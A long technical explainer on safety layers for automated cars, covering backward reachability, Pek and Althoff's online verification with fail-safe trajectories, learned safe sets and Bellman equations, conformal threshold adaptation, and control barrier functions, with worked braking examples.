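Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the follower can brake at 6 m/s² without delay. The follower needs 33.3 m to stop. If the leader may brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, so the gap has to be at least 8.3 m. If the leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the follower can always match it, and the boundary of the safe set is a gap of zero. If the leader might stop instantly, the follower needs the full 33.3 m. The follower is the same in all three cases, so whether a 5 m gap counts as safe depends only on how hard the leader is assumed to brake.

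The results equal the RSS distance with a response time of zero. But $V$ records the smallest gap at any moment, whereas the RSS formula compares only where the cars stop. Suppose the follower is moving at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the leader is moving at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Their stopping distances are 56.25 m and 50 m, so the RSS formula gives a minimum gap of 6.25 m. With that gap, the follower would hit the leader while both were still moving, because it is faster for the first 2.5 seconds and would gain 12.5 m in that time. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* uses a separate formula for this case, which the value function already covers.

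The backward method proves that the car can avoid failure under any permitted disturbance if it starts in the safe set. It also proves that, from any state outside the set, some permitted disturbance leads to failure whatever the car does. Both results apply to the model and assume that the equation is solved exactly.

### The cost of a grid

Engineers usually solve the equation on a grid of possible states, storing $V$ at each point. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

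Borquez simulated a small robot car that drives at a fixed 0.3 m/s through a 2 by 5.6 m enclosure with four round obstacles. The car's state has three parts, two for position and one for heading. A grid of these states, spaced 2 cm and 2 degrees apart, has 101 × 281 × 181 points, or about 5.1 million, and takes up 20 megabytes at four bytes per point. Adding a hundred possible speeds would bring the total to 2 gigabytes. A second car with its own position, heading and speed, again at a hundred values each, would multiply that by 100 million, to about 200 petabytes, and a busy junction can have a dozen road users.

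Several methods reduce the computation required. In the car-following example, tracking the gap between the cars replaces tracking their two positions. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that split some problems into several smaller ones, and a fast method for vehicles whose equations of motion are linear. Neural networks can approximate $V$ without a grid, but the approximation has errors of its own.

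A stored solution also works only for the failure set it was computed for. If one of the obstacles in Borquez's enclosure moved, the computer would have to recompute the solution. Backward reachability is therefore much better suited to problems that have few variables and recur in the same form, such as following another car, than to driving on a street with parked vans, cyclists and crossing traffic.

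### Forwards from the traffic

The safety layer from Matthias Althoff's research group at the Technical University of Munich checks only whether the car has at least one escape from its current situation, rather than computing the whole safe set. *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes the method for city traffic.

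First, the layer computes a forward reachable set for each nearby road user, meaning all the states it could reach by a given time. Collision checks need only the area the road user might occupy. Koschi's 2021 dissertation, *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, describes the steps. The layer starts from the road user's measured position and speed, allowing for measurement error. It then includes every movement within set limits on speed and acceleration, except those that break traffic rules.

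The area a car could occupy grows quickly with time. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², and is expected to exceed a 50 km/h limit by no more than 20%. After one second, its possible positions span 5 m of road. After three seconds, they span almost 36 m, because the car could have stopped after 10 m or travelled more than 45 m.

The driving policy proposes a trajectory that lasts several seconds. By its end, the occupied areas may cover most of the road, so the layer checks only a short first part of the proposed trajectory. It also plans a fail-safe trajectory that branches off where this part ends and brings the car to a standstill somewhere it is allowed to stop, which excludes the middle of a junction. If both the first part and the fail-safe trajectory stay clear of every occupied area, the car may drive the first part.

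While it does so, the layer tries to verify the next proposal in the same way. If the proposal passes, the car switches to the new trajectory. Otherwise, the car stays on the old one and, when the first part runs out, follows the fail-safe trajectory to a stop. Normal driving resumes as soon as a later proposal passes.

The proof is by induction, as for RSS. The car starts parked, and in each cycle it has either a newly verified trajectory or the previous one, which already avoids a collision whatever other road users legally do. If the planning software fails or a calculation takes too long, the car may therefore stop unnecessarily, but it will not cause a collision.

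### Where an escape may end

A fail-safe trajectory lasts only a few seconds, so its final state must be safe indefinitely. A standstill in a permitted place meets this condition. Pek and Althoff also accept states in which the car could still avoid the vehicle ahead by braking or swerving into the next lane.

A car can often wait longer to swerve than to brake. One set of experiments limited braking to 4 m/s² and sideways acceleration to 8 m/s², with a delay of 0.3 seconds for either. Under these limits, a car travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) has to start braking 28.3 m before a stationary obstacle. Moving 3.5 m sideways takes just over 1.2 seconds, including the delay, so the car could start to swerve 17.2 m before the obstacle if the next lane is free.

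The choice of braking force is a compromise. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) notes that a gentler stop takes longer, so the layer has to predict further ahead, the occupied areas grow, and more proposals fail the check. Braking from 13.9 m/s takes 7 seconds at 2 m/s² and 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s². The paper uses 4 m/s², well below what a car can achieve on a dry road.

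These accepted states are only part of the maximal safe set, so a car that fails the check may still have an escape that the planner overlooked. Koschi and co-authors developed a separate test that can show that no escape exists. They compute a slightly enlarged version of the car's own forward reachable set and remove every position that collides with something. If nothing remains, there is no escape. In one simulation, a car travelling at 20 m/s approached an obstacle in its lane. Their planner could still find an escape after 0.72 seconds, and the test ruled one out from 0.79 seconds, so the last chance to escape fell between those times.

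### Tests with a BMW

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series car. In some of them, a deliberately bad planner proposed driving at random speeds and weaving from side to side. With this planner, the car accelerated towards a foam dummy vehicle without reacting to it. After seven seconds, the safety layer took over at about 10 m/s and stopped the car directly in front of the dummy.

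In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the car changed lanes to avoid a foam pedestrian, with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², the highest in the series. The layer prevented a collision in every experiment. A real car performed these manoeuvres, which is good evidence that it can follow the planned escapes. But the traffic was simple, and the researchers knew the other road users' movements in advance or simulated them.

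To find out how often the layer would intervene in real traffic, the researchers recorded a person driving a 17 km route near Munich four times on an afternoon in March 2019. They later ran the layer on the recordings, treating the driver's steering and acceleration as the proposal. In the drive with the most interventions, which is the one they report, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. A drive took about 23 minutes, so the failed checks correspond to roughly 23 seconds of driving.

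The researchers examined each failure by hand. The percentages they give correspond to the following counts:

| Cause of the failed check | Checks |
|---|---|
| *Intervention justified* | *47* |
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| Sensors too uncertain about the surroundings | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 |
| *Intervention not needed* | *54* |
| Right-of-way rule missing from the prediction | 33 |
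| Planning software found no solution | 14 |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area to park | 7 |

More than half of the interventions were false alarms. Engineers could fix the causes of most of them, and the longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. But the proposals came from a human driver, and the car never acted on the layer's decisions. A learned policy might trigger the layer more or less often, and if the car did act on those decisions, one intervention could lead to another.

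The 2020 paper tests the layer with different planners, using a simulated car in three scenes that the researchers recorded in city traffic. One planner ignored all other road users, to imitate a learning system that had not yet learned to avoid collisions. In one scene, the car had to turn left across the path of oncoming cars and a cyclist. The layer stopped it before the junction and let it turn once the cyclist had passed. With the planner that ignored traffic, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² and then waited for less than two seconds.

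In the second scene, a man looking at his phone walked into the road. With all three planners, the layer slowed the car in time. It had to intervene repeatedly with the planner that ignored traffic, but the car still averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s it averaged with a planner that avoided the most likely movements of other road users. In the third scene, a lane change, the layer always had an escape available but never used it.

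These results support the claim that the layer works with any planner, though they cover only three scenes. The recorded road users could not react to the simulated car, and the researchers had relaxed the rule that keeps pedestrians off the road to prepare the layer for the man with the phone. Each check took 177 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.5 m.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to a newer type of driving policy, a large language model that makes the driving decisions. The safety layer verifies those decisions against the areas that other vehicles could occupy.

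### When the worst case fills the road

Both methods have to make assumptions about what other road users might do, and allowing for every physically possible movement leaves the car no safe path. Koschi gives the example of an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, which could steer into the car's lane at any moment. If the layer allowed for that, the two could never pass. Two cars 28 m apart, each travelling at 50 km/h, meet in one second, and in that time a car accelerating sideways at 4 m/s² moves 2 m. Stopping does not help, because a stationary car cannot dodge a driver who steers into it. If the disturbance in the backward method included all these movements, there might be no safe set.

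The Munich researchers therefore aim for what they call legal safety. The car has to avoid collisions whenever others act as traffic law allows, based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, but not for every action they could take. The prediction assumes that drivers stay on the road, do not reverse, change only into lanes going the same way, and keep a safe distance behind the car. It also assumes that pedestrians may use crossings, and that someone already walking towards the road may continue across it. As with RSS, the promise is that the car will not cause a crash.

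Missing rules make this layer more cautious but not less safe, as with the 33 false alarms over right of way, because a rule can only remove movements from the prediction. Rules that people break do make it less safe. If a driver changes lanes illegally, the layer stops applying the lane rule to that driver and looks for a new escape. Koschi acknowledges that this happens only in the next planning cycle, and by then there may be no escape left. For instance, an overtaking car passes a point after which it can no longer drop back safely, and it is not safe again until it can complete the manoeuvre. The Munich group proposed choosing trajectories that keep the stretch between these two points as short as possible.

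Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because it relies on other drivers to behave sensibly. Their own guarantee still makes an assumption about other drivers, that they obey the law, though this allows for a wider range of behaviour. The guarantee also depends on the limits assumed for other vehicles' motion. In the BMW experiments, they were assumed to brake at no more than 5 m/s². A car that legally made an emergency stop at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h would stop 7.2 m short of the nearest stopping point predicted.

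The model of the car can also be wrong, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from its model. Schoellig and colleagues say engineers can either treat the error as a disturbance with known limits or describe it with probabilities. If engineers know only that the brakes will deliver between 5 and 6 m/s², the backward method treats the braking rate as a disturbance and assumes the worst case, 5 m/s². The safe distance from the wall at 20 m/s then rises from 33.3 m to 40 m.

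Errors in perception are harder to bound in this way. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. Koschi adds imaginary road users to the prediction in places hidden from the sensors, such as the road behind a parked van. But that does not help with an obstacle that the perception system misclassifies as open road, such as the printed wall in the Fail2Drive tests.

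## How is a safe set learned from data?

Calculating a safe set on a grid requires a model of the car and a state with few variables. Learning the set from data can remove one or both requirements. A safety layer can learn three separate things: the boundary of the safe set, the layer's assumptions about other road users, and the threshold at which it takes over. A layer with a learned threshold might, for example, require a larger margin whenever its recent predictions have been too optimistic.

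Having a neural network learn the boundary of the safe set is the most drastic change because it leaves engineers no formula to inspect. An adaptive threshold can correct some of the network's errors.

### The safety Bellman equation

The safety value function from reachability analysis links each state to the next one. In the notation of reinforcement learning, $s$ is the state, $a$ the command and $s'$ the state one control cycle later. Without disturbances, the link is

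$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, \ell(s),\; \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is again the current distance to failure. An algorithm could start with a guess for $V$ and repeatedly replace it with the value of the right side. But the equation also has wrong solutions. If $\ell$ never falls below −10, a function that equals −10 everywhere satisfies the equation, although it would mean that failure is unavoidable from every state.

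Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, \ell(s),\; \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

The constant −10 no longer fits, because the first term varies from state to state. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove for a version with disturbances that every update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The updates therefore converge to the same solution from any first guess. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 500 updates of every state reduce the largest error to less than 1% of its original size.

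*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the drive continues for another step, and notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted one as $\gamma$ approaches 1. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the boundary is misplaced. For the car that approaches a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², the true boundary is a gap of 33.3 m. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ten control cycles a second, and a margin that keeps falling below zero if the car passes the wall, the discounted value is already positive at 29.8 m, because it averages the margin over time instead of taking the smallest one. A layer that relied on the value's sign would accept a gap of 30 m, which is too short to stop in. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the boundary moves to 32.9 m.

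Designers can compensate by requiring a value somewhat above zero. They can also discount differently, multiplying the margin by a positive factor that depends on time, which cannot change the margin's sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives a learning rule for this version, which keeps the exact boundary.

A safety layer has to judge a proposed command as well as a state. For this it uses $Q(s,a)$, the margin that the car can secure if it carries out $a$ now and drives as safely as possible afterwards:

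$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, \ell(s),\; \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big\}, \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

The training data are transitions, each consisting of a state, a command, the margin and the next state. For each transition, the algorithm computes the right-hand side with the current network and adjusts the network to move $Q(s,a)$ towards the result. Nobody has to write down the car's equations of motion, because the recorded next state already reflects them.

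On the road, the monitor evaluates $Q(s,\pi(s))$ for the policy's proposal $\pi(s)$. If the result is below a threshold, the layer sends the command with the highest $Q$ instead. One network provides both the monitor and the fallback manoeuvre, and the layer does not need to simulate anything.

### Why a crash penalty gives a different answer

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and developers often include safety by subtracting points for a crash. Suppose a policy gains one point for each second it saves and loses 1,000 for a crash. Pulling into a small gap saves 20 seconds but leads to a crash one time in a hundred. On average this gains 20 − 10 = 10 points, so training reinforces it. With a penalty of 10,000, the policy would learn to avoid this gap but would still enter one with a 0.1% crash risk.

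The safety equation does not reward saving time. Pulling into a gap takes the car out of the safe set if another driver could then cause a crash while staying within the assumed limits, however rarely drivers behave that way. Jiang and colleagues call penalties in the reward a soft constraint that depends heavily on how well the designer chose them.

If the reward consists only of crash penalties and the car's motion is fully predictable, the best achievable total is zero exactly in the safe set, the states from which the car can avoid a crash. But the total is zero whether the car has 1 m to spare or 100 m, so a safety layer can't use it to detect that the boundary is near. When traffic is unpredictable, the total measures average risk, not the worst case.

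### Learning from emergency manoeuvres

Jiang and colleagues learned a safe set from real driving. Five professional test drivers made more than 300 emergency manoeuvres around a stationary obstacle in a Changan Deepal SL03 passenger car. Adding mirrored and shifted copies brought the dataset to about 4.4 million transitions, with 35% of the trajectories ending in a collision. Their margin covers both the distance to the obstacle and the car's stability, since a swerve that misses the obstacle can still end in a spin.

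The term $\max_{a'} Q$ covers every possible command, including ones that no recorded driver tried in that situation, and the network may greatly overestimate how safe those are. The researchers therefore estimated $V$ only from commands in the recordings, giving more weight to the safer ones. They also gave more weight to states near the boundary.

The set was used to train a steering policy, not to override one. In simulation, the policy was penalized whenever it left the set, and it passed the obstacle and reached its target in every run. A policy penalized based only on the current margin also avoided every collision, but reached the target in only 70% of runs.

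The researchers then tested the first policy in the real car at about 15 m/s, with stability control switched off. The surface had a friction coefficient of about 0.3, typical of packed snow, so the tyres could exert a force of at most about 30% of the weight on them. The car's peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s and its largest steering angle was 5.0°, compared with 1.24 m/s and 11.3° under a conventional emergency planner. This suggests that the learned set reflects how the real car moves, at least around one stationary obstacle.

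### Training on near misses

Another approach keeps the car's equations of motion but replaces the grid with a neural network. DeepReach, introduced in 2021, picks random states, measures how far the network is from satisfying the reachability equation at each one, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Training starts with the end of the period considered and works back to earlier times. But few random states lie near the safe set's boundary, where accuracy matters most.

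Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, generate trajectories that only just stay safe. Each one touches the edge of the road without crossing it, so the car is moving parallel to the edge at that moment. The method finds these points and traces the motion backwards in time, using Pontryagin's principle, a classical result in optimal control, to find the steering and braking that led there. For a car approaching a wall, the trajectory that only just stays safe ends with the car stopped at the wall. Tracing it backwards under full braking gives a speed of 20 m/s at 33.3 m from the wall, which is the boundary found earlier.

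The researchers compared this with uniform sampling for a racing car on an oval track. After a short training run, a small network's failure rate fell from 66% with uniform sampling to 30%. A larger network's rate fell only from 50% to 45%. The gap narrowed with longer training, which brought the rate down to 8%. The researchers also scored each learned set's overlap with a reference set, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). After medium-length training, the small network scored 0.73, compared with 0.46 for uniform sampling, which produced a set that was too large. The reference was a bigger neural network, because nobody can compute the exact set for this car.

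The team then installed the layer in a full-size car that a human driver raced around an oval with 3 m on either side of the centreline. The layer changed the angle of the front wheels by up to 0.6 radians (34°) and cut the drive torque by more than 1,200 Nm as the car entered the turns. This slowed the car from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s, and it stayed on the track. In a simulation of one turn, the driver's own commands sent the car off the outside edge. Each calculation took about 3 milliseconds.

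### Training against an adversary

Neither of those sets accounts for the worst disturbance that traffic or the road might cause during the next step. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes the disturbance $d$ an input to the value, giving $Q(s,a,d)$, and trains two opposing networks. The controller network is trained to choose commands that raise $Q$. The disturbance network receives each command and is trained to choose the disturbance that lowers $Q$ most. It learns faster than the controller so that the controller always trains against a nearly worst-case disturbance.

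The result is a control barrier function, a function that is non-negative on the safe set and may fall only at a limited rate. The layer looks for the command closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

$$\min_d Q(s,a,d) \ge \beta(V(s)),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much of the present margin must remain after one step. Finding the worst disturbance for every possible command would take too long while driving, so a further network, trained against many different controllers, supplies it.

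Oh and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a simulated four-legged robot, but not on a car. For the pendulum, the learned set nearly matched the maximal safe set, which a computer can calculate for a system this small. The robot had 36 state variables, and another network chose where and in which direction to push it, with up to 50 newtons. Their layer kept the robot from falling in all 50 trials. A layer that switched to the fallback at the last moment succeeded in 38%, and the robot stayed up in 16% without any layer. The researchers attribute the switching layer's poor result to small network errors that left no time to recover. Some of the same researchers had earlier used a similar rule, without disturbances, in a layer for assisted motor racing.

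### Road conditions as an input

A safety layer that assumes a dry road brakes too late on a wet one. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single network rather than one for each surface. The network's inputs include the friction coefficient, the shape of the track over the next 254 m and the strength of the disturbances to allow for. It therefore represents a family of safe sets, and the layer uses the one that matches the current conditions.

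The researchers trained the safety layer on 27 racing circuits and tested it in simulation on 11 others, with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. The driving policy was a controller deliberately tuned to go too fast, and without the layer it left the track in every run. With the layer, it never left the track as long as the layer used the correct friction coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.92, the car averaged 13.07 m/s with the layer, compared with 13.16 m/s for networks trained separately on each test track. A network trained only for 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6.

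The next test gave the layer the wrong friction coefficient:

| True friction | Friction the layer assumed | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

Errors of up to about 0.1 in the grip estimate did no harm. Overestimating grip leads to late intervention, as with the fixed braking rule. Underestimating it is also dangerous, because the layer computes steering and drive commands for a car with less grip than the real one, and those commands can take the car off the track. A pessimistic parameter is therefore not necessarily safer when the layer steers as well as brakes. In a variant that took the lowest value over a range of 10% either side of the estimate, no run left the track, and the car averaged 12.66 m/s.

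In trials with a full-size electric car, a professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor on dry tarmac. The car reached 20.8 m/s and accelerations of almost 1g, and its centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session. The safe set covers only the centre of gravity, so a wheel could have crossed the line. The safety layer also kept the car inside when it assumed friction coefficients between 0.80 and 1.00 on a surface measured at 0.92. The real-car trials did not test 0.72 or 1.12, the values at which failures began in simulation.

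They also timed an automatic racing controller with three versions of the network. Laps on the oval averaged 18.43 seconds with a network trained on the test site's tracks and 18.08 seconds with one trained without them. The car's measured acceleration differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions, but the layer still kept the car in the corridor. These results are the best evidence that a learned set can work on a real car near its limits, but they come from an empty site with two track shapes and do not cover other traffic.

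### From camera images

The methods described so far start from measured positions and speeds. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021), Chen, Francis and colleagues learned the safety value for a simulated racing car directly from its camera view and speed. Newer methods use an encoder to compress the image into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$. A network called a world model then predicts the latent state that will follow each command.

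*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how engineers build a safety layer on top of a world model. They train a classifier on labelled images to supply the margin $\ell(z)$, then use reinforcement learning inside the world model to find $V(z)$. The car can therefore go through thousands of simulated crashes without a real collision. Engineers also don't need to define the failure set geometrically, because labelled examples are enough.

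Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, tested such layers in two simple driving simulations. The first shows a car from above as it steers past two obstacles. Without a safety layer, the car spent an average of 8.18 steps per run in collision. A layer built on the vision network DINOv2 reduced this to 4.96, and also retraining the network for safety reduced it to 0.60. The car reached its goal in 98% of runs in all three cases.

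In the harder simulation, CarGoal, a small vehicle with a forward-facing camera has to reach a target among hazards. The retrained layer cut the steps in collision from 61.1 to 30.7, but the vehicle reached its goal in only 26% of runs, compared with 100% without a layer. A good classifier did not reliably lead to a good safety layer. The researchers used the CARLA driving simulator only to test whether classifiers could recognise failures, not to drive with a safety layer.

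*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a layer that works from latent states can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. If a safe and an unsafe scene produce the same latent state, the layer must treat them alike, so it either blocks a safe command or passes a dangerous one. The camera may also miss the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) simulates a vehicle that must leave a hot area before it overheats, and trains one layer on colour images and another on colour and infrared. The layer trained only on colour images can at best infer the temperature.

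### Where a learned boundary goes wrong

A network can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data, and the safety layer itself can lead the car into such situations. The CarGoal data, for example, came from a policy driving without a layer. Once a layer overrides the policy, the car gets into positions the policy would never have reached, and the network has to evaluate them without examples. New obstacles, such as the printed wall in the Fail2Drive tests, cause the same problem.

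Even in familiar situations, small errors matter near the boundary. If the network overestimates the margin by 1 m for the car approaching a wall at 20 m/s, the layer brakes 1 m too late and the car hits the wall at 3.5 m/s. The average error over all states could still be very low, since most of them are far from the boundary. Networks also tend to fit smooth functions, but the true value can change abruptly where the best escape switches from braking to swerving. Smoothing out that change can move the boundary in either direction.

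Smoothness is useful, however, when a safety layer corrects commands gradually. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show that the usual classifiers give margins that change too sharply for such a layer. After they trained a smoother margin, a robot arm completed twice as many tasks as it did with switching.

The most basic problem is that the learned set is not guaranteed to be controlled-invariant. The training error measures how well the network satisfies the safety equation on average, but a single state from which every command leaves the set breaks invariance. The car can therefore pass every check and still reach a state where no command can keep it safe. Since the monitor and the fallback come from the same network, an error in $Q$ can make the monitor accept a bad proposal and the fallback choose a bad command.

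### Checking the set after training

A formal proof would have to cover every state in the set. Software can calculate limits on a network's output over a small box of states and repeat this until the boxes cover the whole set. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables, the same problem that made engineers give up the grid.

Statistical verification is cheaper. Engineers draw random states from the learned set, simulate the fallback from each and count the failures. If none of $N$ independent runs fails, they can state with confidence $1-\eta$ that the share of failing states is at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

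$$N \ge \frac{\ln \eta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Showing that at most 0.1% of states in the set fail, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, requires 13,809 runs without a failure. If some runs fail, the set can be shrunk by raising the minimum value a state needs to be included, then tested again with new samples.

The result describes states drawn at random, whereas a safety layer works mostly near the boundary. If the bad 0.1% of states are there, a car that keeps approaching the boundary will encounter them much more often than one time in a thousand. The result also depends on the simulator. Sahin and colleagues point out that such guarantees usually apply to one set of dynamics and constraints, and that covering a continuous range of tracks and friction coefficients needs more work. They call their set "uncertified" and rely on the test results.

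Oh and colleagues mention a different check that runs while the robot or car is moving. Before the layer accepts a command, a fast simulator simulates the fallback against the learned disturbance. This compromise combines a learned fallback with a conventional monitor, but loses some of the speed that made the network attractive.

### Adaptive conformal filtering

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, leave the learned set as it is and adjust the threshold during the drive. Their method, ACoFi, compares each prediction with what happens next. When the car carries out a command $a_t$, the network has predicted $Q(s_t,a_t)$. One cycle later the layer has a new image and can compute the right-hand side of the safety equation, $R_t$. It records only errors on the optimistic side:

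$$S_t = \max\{\,Q(s_t,a_t) - R_t,\; 0\,\}.$$

From these errors the layer calculates a safety margin $q_t$, large enough to cover a share $1-\alpha_t$ of those recorded so far. The policy's next proposal passes only if

$$Q(s,\pi(s)) \ge q + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s),$$

where $q$ is the latest margin and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest learned value that the designers want to allow. After each cycle, the layer updates $\alpha_t$:

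$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - e_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded $q_t$ (a miss) and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the miss rate the designers accept, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the layer adapts. In the toy-car tests, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\lambda$ was 0.05, so each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which tends to raise the threshold, and each correct prediction raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. Five misses in a row bring $\alpha_t$ from 0.2 to zero, at which point the threshold becomes infinite and the layer switches to the fallback whatever the policy proposes.

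The guarantee concerns the share of misses over $T$ cycles:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

With these settings and $\alpha_1 = 0.2$, the right-hand side is $17/T$. At ten cycles a second, the share of misses is within 2.8 percentage points of 20% after one minute. After five seconds the limit is 34 points, which is too loose to be useful. In the long run, therefore, the policy's own commands lead to a learned value below $\varepsilon$ in at most a share $\alpha$ of cycles.

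Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It holds even if the road differs from the training data, because the proof makes no assumption about where the data come from. But it covers the learned value, not crashes, and it does not limit when the misses occur, so they could all fall in the seconds before a collision. It also does not show that the fallback works, and the paper describes the fallback only as the safest policy available.

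They tested ACoFi on the toy car and in CarGoal. With the toy car moving as in training, the learned value fell below the threshold in an average of 1.2 of about 600 steps with a fixed threshold and never with ACoFi, which used the fallback about twice as often. When the researchers randomly disturbed the speed and steering, the numbers were 3.4 and 2.4. The differences in CarGoal were larger:

| Average over 1,000 steps in CarGoal | Steps with an unsafe learned value | Steps using the fallback | Goals reached |
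|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With $\alpha = 0.2$, ACoFi reduced unsafe steps by about three quarters compared with a fixed threshold, without using the fallback more. The improvement probably comes from better-timed interventions. However, both layers eliminated most of the vehicle's progress, and the network itself classified which steps were unsafe. The researchers assume that errors in the learned value increase with real danger.

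That assumption fails when the network is consistently wrong. If it mistakes a printed wall for open road, it predicts a high value and then computes another high value from the next image, so it records no error. The threshold stays low until the car is close enough for the image to change, and by then it may be too late to brake.

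## When does the safety layer take over, and how much does it change?

Two safety layers that enforce the same safe set can make a car drive very differently if they use different rules for when to intervene and how much to change the learned driving policy's commands. One might leave the policy alone until the last possible moment and then brake fully, while another might start to limit the policy's commands 20 m earlier and never need full braking.

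### Waiting for the boundary

The simplest rule is the least-restrictive switch. It uses the safety value function $V$, the smallest margin to failure that the car can still secure, and the best safe control $u^*$:

$$u = \begin{cases} \pi(x) & \text{if } V(x) > 0 \\ u^*(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the car that approaches a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², $V$ is the gap minus the stopping distance of 33.3 m. The switch passes every command at 60 m and at 34 m, then brakes fully at 33.3 m. RSS is similar, since it requires its proper response only once a distance has become too short.

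Switching this late gives the policy as much freedom as possible, because any later intervention would fail. But it leaves no margin for a small error in the measured gap or in a learned value. Researchers blamed this lack of margin for the four-legged robot's frequent falls under a switching layer. Designers can add a buffer by having the layer act when $V$ falls below some positive number, as the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does in its version of the rule. With a buffer of 2 m, the car would start braking at 35.3 m. Even then, the command jumps from whatever the policy proposed to full braking within one control cycle.

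### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function $h$ allows a more gradual intervention. Like $V$, it is zero or positive inside the safe set. The layer then limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

The constant $\alpha$ is a rate. If it is 1 per second, the car may use up its margin at up to 20 m/s when the margin is 20 m, but only up to 10 m/s when the margin is 10 m. If the condition holds at every moment, $h$ never falls below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which is never negative, so the car can approach the boundary but cannot cross it.

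For the car and the wall, take $h = d - v^2/2b$. The gap $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$ and the speed changes at the rate $u$, so $\dot h = -v - (v/b)u$. Putting this into the condition and solving for $u$ gives the highest acceleration that the layer allows:

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\alpha$ = 1 per second, the limit for a car still travelling at 20 m/s is as follows:

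| Gap to the wall | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration under the barrier condition | Least-restrictive switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² | Passes any command |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 | Passes any command |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² | Passes any command |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² | Brakes fully |

A policy that holds 20 m/s therefore reaches the limit 53.3 m from the wall, one second before the switch would act. If the policy keeps proposing to hold its speed, the braking builds to 3 m/s² over about three quarters of a second and peaks at about 5.4 m/s² when the car has slowed to roughly 5 m/s. The car then creeps towards the wall without reaching it.

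The rate is a design choice. At 0.5 per second, the car could hold 20 m/s only until it was 73.3 m from the wall. At 2 per second, it could hold that speed until 43.3 m, and as the rate rises further, the rule behaves more like the switch. The safe set is the same at every rate, so two layers with identical guarantees can have very different intervention counts.

The layer still has to choose one of the allowed commands. It takes the one closest to the policy's proposal:

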